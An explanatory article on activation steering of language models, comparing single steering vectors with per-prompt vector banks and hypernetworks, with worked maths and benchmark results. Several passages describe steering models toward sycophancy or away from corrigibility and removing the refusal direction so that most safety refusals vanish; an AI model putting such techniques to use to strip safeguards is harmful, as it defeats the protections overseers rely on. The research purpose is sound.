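# Steering vectors chosen or generated for each prompt: vector banks and hypernetworks

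## What a steering vector is, and what it means to choose one for each prompt

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it writes, without retraining it. An operator chooses a place inside the model and adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the values the model computes there. A suitable vector makes the model's answers more truthful, more flattering, more inclined to refuse, or more likely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Most work fits one vector for each behaviour and uses it for every prompt, but in 2025 and 2026 several groups built systems that use a different vector for each prompt. Whether that is worth the extra work depends on how much the most suitable vector varies between prompts.

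### Activations and the vector that changes them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that appears in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*).

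Each layer computes something from the current activation and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from its final state. Part of what each layer adds comes from attention heads, parallel units that move information between token positions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes a head as mapping the stream into a smaller space, bringing in information from other tokens there, and mapping the result back. One can add a vector either to the stream or to the output of a head.

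In its standard form steering is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the strength, the number that multiplies v before it is added to h. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that several established methods fit this form and differ mainly in how they obtain v. The vector is usually added at every token the model generates. Later layers all take input from the residual stream, so a change at one layer affects the rest of the computation.

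A negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called this a great idea at a strength of 2 and declined to recommend the diet at a strength of −2.

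### Fitting a single vector

The usual raw material is a set of contrastive pairs, each made up of two texts that differ in whether they show the target behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. One of them asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. One text of the pair ends with the letter for yes and the other with the letter for no, and everything before that letter is identical. (The question comes from a set on corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction.) The researchers recorded the activation at the answer letter in both texts, subtracted one from the other, and averaged over all N pairs:

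v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

This is the mean difference. The subtraction cancels most of what the two texts share, such as topic and wording, and leaves their differences.

Panickssery and colleagues named the whole procedure contrastive activation addition (CAA). It adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer, at all token positions after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and lowered it to 0.45 at strength −1. The sycophancy vector had little effect on the same kind of test (0.63 to 0.60), so the method works better for some behaviours than others, even among those its inventors chose.

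Inference-time intervention (ITI) steers attention heads. Li and colleagues trained a small linear classifier on the output of each head in LLaMA 7B to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the classifiers did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3 percent accuracy. The researchers steered only the heads with the most accurate classifiers, settling on 48, and scaled each head's vector by how much that head's activations normally vary along it. They tried both the classifier's weights and the mean difference as the direction, and used the mean difference because it worked better. But Im and Li use the name ITI for the version with the classifier's weights, so results labeled ITI do not always come from the same method.

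The mean difference works well for a mathematical reason. Im and Li prove that, of all single vectors, it gives the smallest average squared distance between the steered unwanted activation, h⁻ + v, and its wanted partner, h⁺. They point out that this result is about an average, so the mean difference may not be the best vector for a particular example.

*Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of where an average can go wrong. If the goal is "safe" answers, the safe answer to a request for help with a crime is a refusal, while the safe answer to a question about a symptom may be a recommendation to see a doctor. To use invented coordinates, suppose refusing needs a push of (4, 0), recommending a doctor needs a push of (0, 4), and the training data contain equal numbers of both. The mean difference is then (2, 2), which is the wrong push for every prompt.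 Its squared error is 8 on each prompt, and no single vector can achieve a lower average.

With two stored vectors, the error is zero if each prompt gets the right one, but using the wrong one gives an error of 32, four times that of the compromise. In this toy case, choosing beats averaging only if the choice is correct more than three times in four.

### Direction and strength

No value of the strength α reaches either target in that example, because changing α only moves the activation along the line through (2, 2), and neither target lies on that line. Changing v gives a different line. The two adjustments are easy to confuse because both make steering "adaptive", but they solve different problems.

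Even strength alone is hard to set. Panickssery and colleagues limited the strengths they used because larger ones degraded the text, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning between too little effect and too much damage. To measure how narrow the usable range is, Raj looked across four models and seven behaviours for the strength that changed behaviour most while lowering scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a set number of percentage points. On fresh data, 37.5 percent of the chosen nonzero settings still met both conditions when the permitted loss was 1 point, and 72.7 percent did when it was 3 points.

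The best strength can also differ from prompt to prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed strength often gave poor results across diverse inputs. One possible reason, given in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), is that CAA adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour the model already shows in that context.

Several methods adjust only α. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes two of them. CAST turns steering on or off for each input based on how closely the model's activations resemble stored reference vectors. MERA scales the steering strength according to the activation's distance from a boundary between unwanted and wanted examples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, PSR, which uses a learned gate to vary the strength from token to token.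 In all three, the vector's direction stays fixed. Their successes are evidence that prompts need different steering strengths, but leave open whether prompts need different directions.

### What the vector can depend on

Two kinds of system supply a new direction. A vector bank is a stored set of steering vectors for one goal, and a selector is the rule or trained model that chooses which of them to use on a given prompt. For safe answers, the bank might hold one vector toward refusal and another toward recommending a doctor, with a selector that distinguishes criminal requests from medical ones. A hypernetwork is a network whose output serves as parameters of another network. In steering, that output is the steering vector. Unlike a bank, which is limited to its stored vectors and mixtures of them, a hypernetwork can produce vectors that nobody stored, including bad ones.

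It helps to sort methods by what they take into account when the model runs. Write x for the user's prompt and s for the steering request, a written description of the wanted behaviour that is separate from the prompt. There are four cases:

- Nothing, written v. The same vector goes to every prompt. CAA and ITI both work this way, and such a single vector is the natural baseline for anything more elaborate.
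- The steering request, written v(s). Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, fine-tuned a small language model to turn a description of a concept directly into a vector. A new request then needs no new training examples, but for any one request every prompt still gets the same vector.
- The user's prompt, written v(x). The goal stays fixed and the vector varies. Parekh and colleagues trained a small network to predict the vector from the activation at the last token of the prompt, in a model that accepts images as well as text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, instead pick from a pool of stored directions the one that best matches the current activation.
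- Both, written v(x, s). The main version of HyperSteer, a hypernetwork by Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, combines the written request with the steered model's own activations on the prompt.

A v(x, s) system may beat a single vector because it learned from thousands of requests rather than because it uses the prompt. Measuring what the prompt contributes requires comparing v(x, s) with a v(s) system that had the same training.

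### The AxBench score

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods with each other and with prompting and fine-tuning. Its core set has 500 concepts, each with a short written description and 144 training examples, half of which show the concept. The researchers test two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For each concept, they draw ten everyday instructions and steer the model toward the concept as it answers. They use five of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to compute the final score.

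A second language model acts as judge. It rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well the response expresses the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I), and how fluent it is (F). The AxBench score is the harmonic mean of the three, which Yang and colleagues write out as

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with a score of 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Take a response with ratings of 2, 1 and 2. The sum in the denominator is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so the score is 1.5. A response rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This severity is deliberate. A model that repeats the name of the concept over and over expresses it perfectly and is useless.

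A single response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the mean difference averaged 0.322. Because every nonzero score is at least 1, at most about a third of the responses can have scored above 0. In the same test, a vector trained by gradient descent, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.630, and a written prompt averaged 1.075. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the three averages were 0.178, 0.509 and 0.731, in the same order. The mean difference is therefore a weak baseline on AxBench, and prompting is a stronger one.

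The instruction rating also measures less than its name suggests. The judge's instructions tell it to consider only whether the response is on topic, so a relevant but wrong answer can still earn a 2. A high AxBench score shows that steering left the model fluent and on topic, but not that the model can still do arithmetic.

### TruthfulQA and truth-times-info

The other common test is TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score.

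They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised. In their original tests, 58 percent of the best model's answers were truthful, but only 21 percent were both truthful and informative. For their human participant, the figures were 94 and 87 percent.

Truth-times-info multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so an evasive answer gets a low or zero score. Li and colleagues used this measure to compare directions for ITI. Unsteered LLaMA 7B scored 30.5 percent. Steering it with a random direction gave 31.2 percent, with the classifier's weights 34.8 percent, and with the mean difference 42.3 percent.

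The combined measure can also fall even though the truth rate rises. When Wang and colleagues applied ITI to Llama 2 7B, the truth rate rose from 0.937 to 0.957, but the share of informative answers fell from 0.630 to 0.549, and truth-times-info fell from 0.567 to 0.509.

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable because the judges differ. Lin and colleagues used human ratings for their main results, Li and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, and Wang and colleagues used fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. Comparing methods within one study, on the same model and with the same judge, is safer.

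## Checking whether one vector is enough

Two tests that take little compute help show whether different prompts need different directions. Both use material already available after fitting a single vector. The first compares the activation differences from the contrastive pairs with each other, and the second applies the single vector and measures its effect on each prompt.

### How well the differences agree

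Dividing the activation difference for each contrastive pair by its length gives n differences of length 1, d₁ to dₙ, which vary only in direction. The cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Let c be the average cosine over all i ≠ j, and let m be the mean of all n differences.

The squared length of m is m·m, which expands into n² dot products divided by n². In n of these, both factors are the same difference, so the product is 1. The other n(n − 1) involve two distinct differences and average c. Therefore

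|m|² = (n + n(n − 1)c) / n² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c

The length |m| is also the average cosine between the differences and the mean direction, m/|m|. The cosine for one difference is dᵢ·m/|m|. Averaging over all the differences replaces dᵢ with m, which gives m·m/|m| = |m|.

For example, the differences (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of −0.6, so the formula gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the squared length of their mean. The mean is (0.2, 0.4), and its length is 0.447. Each difference has a cosine of 0.447 with the mean, even though the two differences point well over 90 degrees apart. A positive average cosine with the mean is therefore weak evidence of a shared direction, because this average can never be negative.

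The average cosine also depends on the number of pairs. If the differences have nothing in common and c is 0, then |m| is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. An average cosine of 0.3 is therefore strong evidence of a shared direction if there are 250 pairs, but no evidence if there are only 10.

The average cosine can be high even when the prompts fall into two groups that need different pushes. In the earlier example of safe answers, half the prompts needed a push of (4, 0) and half a push of (0, 4). Pairwise cosines are 1 within each half and 0 between the halves, so with many pairs c is about 0.5 and the average cosine with the mean is about 0.71. Checking the spread of pairwise cosines as well as the average can reveal such groups.

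### Measuring each prompt separately

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how much one vector's effect varies between prompts. They applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score (its logit) for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. Its slope measures how well steering works, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

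In several of the sets, nearly half the questions had negative slopes. The average slope for each behaviour correlated at 0.769 between the two models, so how hard a behaviour is to steer depends mostly on the behaviour itself and its data. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the distribution of slopes more often had two peaks, sometimes with one below zero.

Two peaks may partly reflect how the answers are labelled rather than a need for two vectors. Tan and colleagues found that steering worked better when the wanted answer had a particular label (A or B, Yes or No), and that the favoured label differed between behaviours. This explained part of the variation in steering, even though they had balanced the labels in the training data. A bank built from such peaks might contain one vector for each answer label, which would be useless for ordinary text.

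In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why steering vectors are unreliable, using 36 sets of questions, each about one behaviour. One set tests the preference for quick rewards, for example by asking whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun fitted a CAA vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat on 250 questions and tested it at strength 1 on 500 others. Steering pushed a question the wrong way if it lowered the score of the wanted answer relative to the other answer.

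Steering moved about a third of all test questions the wrong way. For individual behaviours the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent, and a vector unrelated to the behaviour would be expected to score roughly 50 percent. Braun also tried seven formats for the training prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples. All seven raised the average score of the desired answers, but the average alone would have hidden that 29 to 43 percent of the questions, depending on the format, moved the wrong way.

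The count treats a tiny push in the wrong direction the same as a large one, even though the tiny push may not change the answer. It is better to also record the size of each shift and whether the answer changed.

Results from multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text either, so a vector for a chatbot needs testing on the kind of text the chatbot will write. When Raj let models write full answers, sycophancy changed as expected: positive steering raised the average score from 2.29 without steering to 2.77, and negative steering lowered it to 1.35. But both directions raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08, and the vector meant to increase refusals slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51.

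### What unreliable vectors have in common

Braun found that when a behaviour's differences pointed in more similar directions, steering had a larger average effect and pushed fewer questions the wrong way. He also divided the length of each raw difference by the length of the steering vector, a ratio that grows when differences cancel out in the average. The ratio centred near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. If the differences are about equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least, so even behaviours that steer well have differences that point in quite different directions.

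The lengths varied by a similar proportion for behaviours that were easy to steer and those that were hard to steer. Braun concludes that inconsistent direction, more than inconsistent length, makes the vectors unreliable. This favours methods that change the direction, although he did not test any.

His second predictor is the discriminability index, d′, which measures how cleanly the wanted and unwanted activations separate along the steering vector. Project every activation onto the line through the two averages, and set the scale so that the unwanted average lies at −1 and the wanted average at 1. Then

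d′ = 2/s

where s is the typical spread of each group (the square root of the mean of their two variances). With a spread of 0.65, d′ is about 3.1 and the groups barely overlap. With a spread of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. A higher d′ went with more reliable steering.

Both predictors are based on correlations from one model and one type of question. In Braun's comparison of formats, putting an instruction before the training questions made the differences agree much more. With that instruction and no answer letter at the end, 10 pairs gave almost the same vector as 500 for most behaviours. But steering was no more reliable. The test questions all had the plain format, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format, but the result is still a reason not to choose training prompts by agreement alone. Agreement is more useful for comparing behaviours within one format.

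These measures also don't reliably identify the individual prompts on which a vector will fail. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an activation's position on the same line predicts success for that example. In three newer models it did for multiple-choice behaviours with a high d′, but the results for free text were inconsistent. The classifier in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* did better, with a macro-F1 of about 0.7 on unseen concepts (1 would be perfect). It uses activations from the first steps of generation, across layers and tokens, so it can make a prediction only after steering has begun.

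### When the layer is at fault

A vector can fail because it was added in the wrong place. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that this explains much of the apparent failure of single-vector (rank-1) steering. They argue that a useful direction often exists but takes a long search to find, and that studies using the same layer for every behaviour wrongly blame the direction instead of their limited search.

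They tested 20 concepts, from "humorous" to "obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge", on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions, giving 500 differences per layer. A judge model rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence. The score was the average of the two ratings, so a coherent answer with no trace of the concept scores about 50.

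The best layer varied by concept, from 28 to 49 in Gemma 27B and from 5 to 45 in Llama. To shorten the search, Robertson and colleagues computed the average pairwise cosine (c in the formula above) at the last token of the prompt in every layer and searched only the 15 layers with the highest values. This cut the average number of trials needed to get within 5 percent of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and the final score hardly changed.

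The shortcut sometimes fails. For the Golden Gate concept in Gemma 2 2B, it led the search to layers 13 and 20, where the vectors scored 46 to 48, about what a fluent model would get without steering. An unrestricted search found layers 24 and 25, where the scores were 53 to 59. A researcher who had tried only layers 13 and 20 could easily have concluded that no single vector works. Robertson and colleagues traced such failures mainly to concepts whose agreement peaks in different layers at the end of the prompt and during the response. For these concepts, they recommend searching the top 15 layers by both measures.

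Hundia and colleagues found a similar result with d′. Across five behaviours and three models, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83 percent of the best available improvement on multiple-choice questions, and trying the top three layers gave 97 percent. There were again exceptions, such as hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the share of target answers from 36 to 48 percent, while the best layer raised it to 80 percent. Each test set had only 50 questions, so small gaps between layers mean little, but this gap is 32 percentage points.

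### What disagreement does not prove

If the differences still disagree when the layer and strength are well chosen, the behaviour may need several vectors, but the disagreement could also have other causes.

Splitting 100 pairs into five clusters leaves about 20 for each, so the resulting vectors may differ by chance. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors fitted to 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while vectors fitted to 200 or more were almost identical. A few unusually long difference vectors can also skew the mean. Scaling every difference to the same length before averaging raised the score of the Golden Gate vector in Gemma 3 27B by 6.5 points, still using a single vector.

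Prompt wording can also change the vector. Braun's seven prompt formats for the same behaviour produced vectors whose pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average. Even nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar average effects, so a selector would have gained little by choosing between them by average effect.

Topic and context matter too. Robertson and colleagues split the variation in direction by source. On average, 42 percent was associated with the question, 16 percent with the instruction pair, and 42 percent with the particular combination of the two. They treat the question's share as a limit on what any single vector can achieve. But with 100 questions and five instruction pairs, random differences alone would produce a question share of about 20 percent. And if a joke about taxes and a joke about cooking produce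 different activation differences, the contrast may reflect the topics and have little to do with humour.

Humour and sycophancy were among the concepts whose direction depended most on the question. Yet in Gemma 3 27B the best single vectors scored 86.6 for humour and 84.8 for sycophancy, slightly above the best of five written prompts (86.0 and 83.9). The search tuned the vectors on the same questions used to score them, so their scores are somewhat inflated. The results still show that a single vector can work well even when a concept's direction depends heavily on the question.

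Across all 60 combinations of concept and model, concepts tended to score lower when differences from the same question agreed with each other much better than differences in general did (a moderate correlation of −0.46). Robertson and colleagues propose choosing among several vectors for such concepts but did not test this.

Refusal is the clearest case of distinct directions having nearly the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of prompt, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made the model refuse more harmful and more harmless prompts, and the balance between the two was nearly the same for every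 direction. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Someone who cares only about whether the model refuses has little reason to store all 11.

One vector is not always enough to stop refusals. When Joad and colleagues removed the component of the activations along the safety direction, most safety refusals disappeared, but the model still refused 30 to 50 percent of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) examines how many dimensions are needed to reliably both induce and suppress a behaviour. One dimension was enough for safety refusals, and any of several different directions worked, but even five dimensions were too few for refusals in general.

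### Why cluster plots are weak evidence

The case for several steering vectors depends on whether the differences between current and target activations form groups. Papers often support it instead with a two-dimensional plot in which the activations themselves form separate clusters. Even if those clusters are real, one vector may be enough. For example, suppose cooking prompts need to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and legal prompts from (10, 10) to (11, 10). The activations form two clusters, but the single vector (1, 0) is exactly right for both. The same question about differences applies to the multi-modal activations that motivate IDEEA, the method of Wang and colleagues.

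The islands may also not be real. Two common plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing thousands of dimensions to two. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) gives an example of well-defined clusters that UMAP itself created. Repeating the plot doesn't rule this out, because the picture can be very stable from run to run even when it fits noise. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) warns that the distances between clusters in such plots may be meaningless. t-SNE can also fail to show clear clusters, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites real datasets where this happened.

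Clusters found in the full space are safer, but they still need a steering test. Robertson and colleagues found that some instruction pairs for the hallucination concept disagreed with the rest, in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 27B. Leaving them out helped Gemma 2 2B but hurt Gemma 3 27B.

### A decision procedure

1. Write test prompts in the format of actual use. Fit the mean difference and try it at several layers and strengths, starting with the layers where agreement or d′ is highest. Choose the setting on one set of prompts and measure it on another. If the result is good enough, stop.
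2. Record the effect on every prompt, and do the same for a random vector of equal length. If most prompts move the right way but by too little or too much, adjust the strength for each prompt before trying new directions.
3. If many prompts move the wrong way, compute the cosines between the differences and compare their average cosine with the mean to 1/√n. Add pairs, equalise the lengths of the differences, and check whether answer letters or wording explain the disagreement. Then fit the vector again.
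4. If the disagreement remains, group the pairs by their differences and fit one vector to each group. Test every vector, including the single one, on new prompts from every group. For a fair comparison, fit them all to the same number of pairs.
5. Build a bank only if each group's own vector clearly beats the single vector on that group's prompts. If the groups fail this test but a single vector still seems inadequate, run an oracle test, which gives each prompt a vector made from its own wanted and unwanted answers. If that brings no gain either, a hypernetwork is unlikely to help.

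## Building a bank of vectors and choosing from it

Building a bank means deciding what to cluster, how many clusters to make, how to compute each vector, and how to choose a vector for a new prompt. Choosing the vector is usually the hardest part, because the selector can use only the prompt, while the training data also include answers.

The main options are to group examples by their activations or by their meaning. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. Its method, ACT, clusters the activation differences between true and false answers to make a language model more truthful. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMAS, which groups questions by meaning and aims to stop models that accept images from describing things the image does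 not show.

### What to cluster

The most direct approach is to cluster the activation differences, one for each contrastive pair. The standard algorithm, K-means, starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each difference to the nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its differences, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Write δᵢ for the difference hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ and v₁ to vₖ for the centres. K-means looks for the centres that minimise

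Σᵢ minⱼ |δᵢ − vⱼ|²

This sum also measures how well a bank steers. Adding vⱼ to the unwanted activation of pair i leaves it at a squared distance of |δᵢ − vⱼ|² from the wanted activation. The sum is therefore the bank's total error when every prompt gets the best stored vector, so K-means fits the bank as if the selector always chose that vector.

Real selectors fall short of that. Clusters of differences are hard to select from because computing δᵢ requires both a wanted and an unwanted answer, and a new prompt comes with neither.

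Grouping prompts by meaning makes it easier to choose a steering vector. A sentence-embedding model maps similar texts to nearby points, so a selector can embed the new prompt and find the nearest group. But prompts on the same topic do not always need the same steering vector. For example, "How do I pick a lock?" and "Who invented the modern lock?" are close in meaning, though only the first calls for caution.

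Another option is to cluster the differences and train a classifier to predict each pair's cluster from its prompt alone. The cluster numbers serve as labels, so no hand labeling is needed. The classifier's accuracy on new prompts shows how well the steering a prompt needs can be predicted from the prompt itself. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the bank will fail even if its vectors are good.

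IDEEA, by Wang and colleagues, clusters the wanted and unwanted activations themselves. (It is separate from ACT, whose lead author is also named Wang.) Someone who already has sensible groups, such as known tasks, can skip clustering.

### How many clusters, and how to make each vector

The number of clusters, k, should be chosen by testing on separate prompts with the real selector, because training error favours large values of k. With the best possible centres, training error never rises as k increases, and it reaches zero when every pair has its own cluster. But as k increases, each vector is computed from fewer pairs, and the selector has more wrong vectors it could pick.

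Published banks of this kind are small. With 408 training questions, ACT uses three clusters, an average of 136 questions each. That is probably enough, since it is not far below the 200 examples at which Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found stable vectors. In a version with 40 questions and two clusters, some clusters held only one or two questions, and Wang and colleagues had to repeat examples to train on them. Yin and colleagues tried two to five clusters and found that four worked best for both of their main models. They compared these options on MME, a benchmark on which they also report results, so those results may be slightly better than they would be on new questions.

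The simplest vector for a cluster is its mean difference. ACT instead normally uses the weights of a linear classifier trained on that cluster's true and false answers. DMAS starts with the mean difference and reduces noise with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation. Each vector also needs a strength and a place in the model, which can differ between clusters.

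Both papers use t-SNE plots to justify having several vectors. They plot the differences between activations rather than the activations themselves, but the groups that appear may still be artefacts of the plot.

### ACT adds every vector instead of choosing one

ACT starts with TruthfulQA, whose questions have on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers. For each question, it averages the activations at the last token of each true answer and subtracts the same average for the false answers. It then clusters these differences with k-means.

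For each cluster and each attention head, ACT then trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the head's activation a and gives a number p between 0 and 1 for how truthful it looks. Each cluster keeps the 24 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, the activation of a head becomes

a′ = a + Σ_c α(1 − p_c(a) + β)v_c

The sum runs over all clusters c. Here α is the overall strength, β is a constant that keeps some push even when the activation looks truthful, and v_c is the cluster's vector, which is zero if the cluster did not keep this head. (The published formula repeats a inside the sum, which would count the head's own output once per cluster. This is presumably a slip.)

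The paper's main settings are α = 12 and β = 0. If a head is on all three clusters' lists and the probes output 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, ACT adds 1.2 times the first vector, 6 times the second and 9.6 times the third.

ACT does not pick a vector, although descriptions of it as a bank of specialised vectors might suggest that it does. Its formula does not identify which cluster the question belongs to. ACT adds more of v_c whenever p_c is low, which may mean that the question resembles those in cluster c and the model is about to get it wrong, or that the question is unlike anything in the probe's training data.

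Adding all the vectors can be worse than averaging them. In the earlier example of safe answers, adding both vectors at full strength gives (4, 4), with a squared error of 16 on every prompt, twice the error of the average. A weighted sum gets close to the right target only if the weights are close to 1 and 0.

ACT nevertheless did well on LLaMA 7B, the model its inventors studied most. Truth-times-info was 23.1 percent without steering, 23.7 with a random direction, 29.9 with ITI's mean difference and 42.3 with ACT. The next-best method in the paper, Mean-Centring, scored 31.6. But its truth rate in the same table is 29.0, and truth multiplied by informativeness cannot exceed truth, so at least one of those figures is wrong and ITI is the safer comparison.

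Other measures make the improvement look smaller. ACT raised the truth rate from 24.0 to 58.0 percent, but the scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 96 to 73 percent. Ten human experts put the truth rate at 23.4 percent without steering and 47.9 percent with ACT, so the automatic judge seems to have overstated the gain by about 10 points. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, ACT picked the correct answer 28.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.7 percent for ITI.

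Prompting alone can also produce much of the improvement. With 40 training questions, ACT scored 39.1. Prompting with TruthfulQA examples and no steering scored 39.5, and combining the two scored 46.6. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, adding ACT to the prompt raised the score only from 48.8 to 50.4.

The experiments used old models. LLaMA 7B came out in 2023 and the newest, LLaMA 3 8B, in 2024. ACT raised truth-times-info in LLaMA 3 from 31.2 to 41.7, so its effect is not limited to the earliest models, but current models are far more capable and were trained differently. The vectors carried over somewhat to other questions. With settings learned on TruthfulQA, LLaMA 7B's score rose from 50.6 to 52.5 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 35.0 to 36.9 on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Steering added about 2 percent to the running time.

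### How much ACT gains from several vectors

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of ACT separately on LLaMA 7B. Their single-vector version is ITI with the classifier's weights.

| Version | Truth rate (%) | Truth-times-info (%) | Push varies with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.0 | 23.1 | – |
| Single vector, constant strength | 29.3 | 27.6 | No |
| Single vector, adaptive strength | 31.3 | 29.7 | In strength only |
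| Several vectors, constant strength | 54.0 | 40.4 | No |
| Full ACT | 58.0 | 42.3 | Yes |

Full ACT beats the single vector by 14.7 points. Using several vectors at constant strength accounts for 12.8 of those points, which appears to be strong evidence for a bank of vectors.

The final column affects how to interpret ACT's 12.8-point gain. ACT adds the vectors of all clusters, so if their strengths are constant, every prompt gets the same sum at a given head, which is equivalent to adding one fixed vector there. If the experiment followed the published formula, the gain came from better fixed vectors rather than from matching vectors to prompts.

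One likely source of the gain is the number of heads, since three lists of 24 can cover up to 72. Each probe may also pick up something useful that a probe trained on all the questions misses. Stronger steering overall could also help, although ACT did not shift the model's next-token predictions more than ITI did. The KL divergence, which measures that shift, was 0.24 for full ACT and 0.27 for ITI with the classifier's weights. Training the same number of probes on three random groups of questions could test whether the clusters matter.

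The adaptive weights are the only part of ACT that depends on the prompt. They add 1.9 points to the version with several vectors and 2.1 points to the version with a single vector, where they can change only the strength of steering and not its direction. These results therefore show no benefit from changing the mixture of directions beyond the benefit of adapting the strength. Adaptive strength could also explain the gains of other systems that mix vectors for each prompt.

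### DMAS retrieves one vector by the meaning of the question

DMAS chooses from a bank of truthfulness vectors, one for each group of similar questions. To build the bank, Yin and colleagues took questions about images from two datasets, AMBER and SEED, and sorted them into four groups by meaning. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so a wrong answer is easy to make by reversing the right one or taking another option. They ran the model on every image and question, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and recorded the outputs of the attention heads at the last token. Each group's vector is the mean difference between the outputs for right and wrong answers, after noise reduction.

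DMAS stores each vector with the average sentence embedding of its group's questions. For a new question, it uses the vector whose stored average has the highest cosine similarity to the question's embedding. Selection doesn't depend on the image, so the same question about two different images retrieves the same vector.

DMAS also adds a visual vector, which does not come from the bank. To make it, the researchers compared activations on a clear image paired with a sentence naming objects in it to activations on a noisy copy paired with a sentence naming objects not in it. DMAS adds the bank vector and the visual vector at separate strengths, each to the attention heads where activations differed most.

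The main tests used LLaVA 1.5 and QwenVL, both with 7 billion parameters. MME consists of yes-or-no questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects. POPE's questions cover only whether an object is present, here in images from the MSCOCO and GQA collections. CHAIR counts invented objects in the model's image descriptions. The baselines are other methods applied while the model runs.

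| Test | Model | No steering | DMAS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, total score | LLaVA 1.5 | 565.33 | 659.99 | 653.33 (DAMO) |
| MME, total score | QwenVL | 587.33 | 633.33 | 628.33 (VAF) |
| POPE accuracy, MSCOCO (%) | LLaVA 1.5 | 81.38 | 86.81 | 87.35 (ICT) |
| POPE accuracy, MSCOCO (%) | QwenVL | 83.71 | 87.63 | 87.53 (ICT) |
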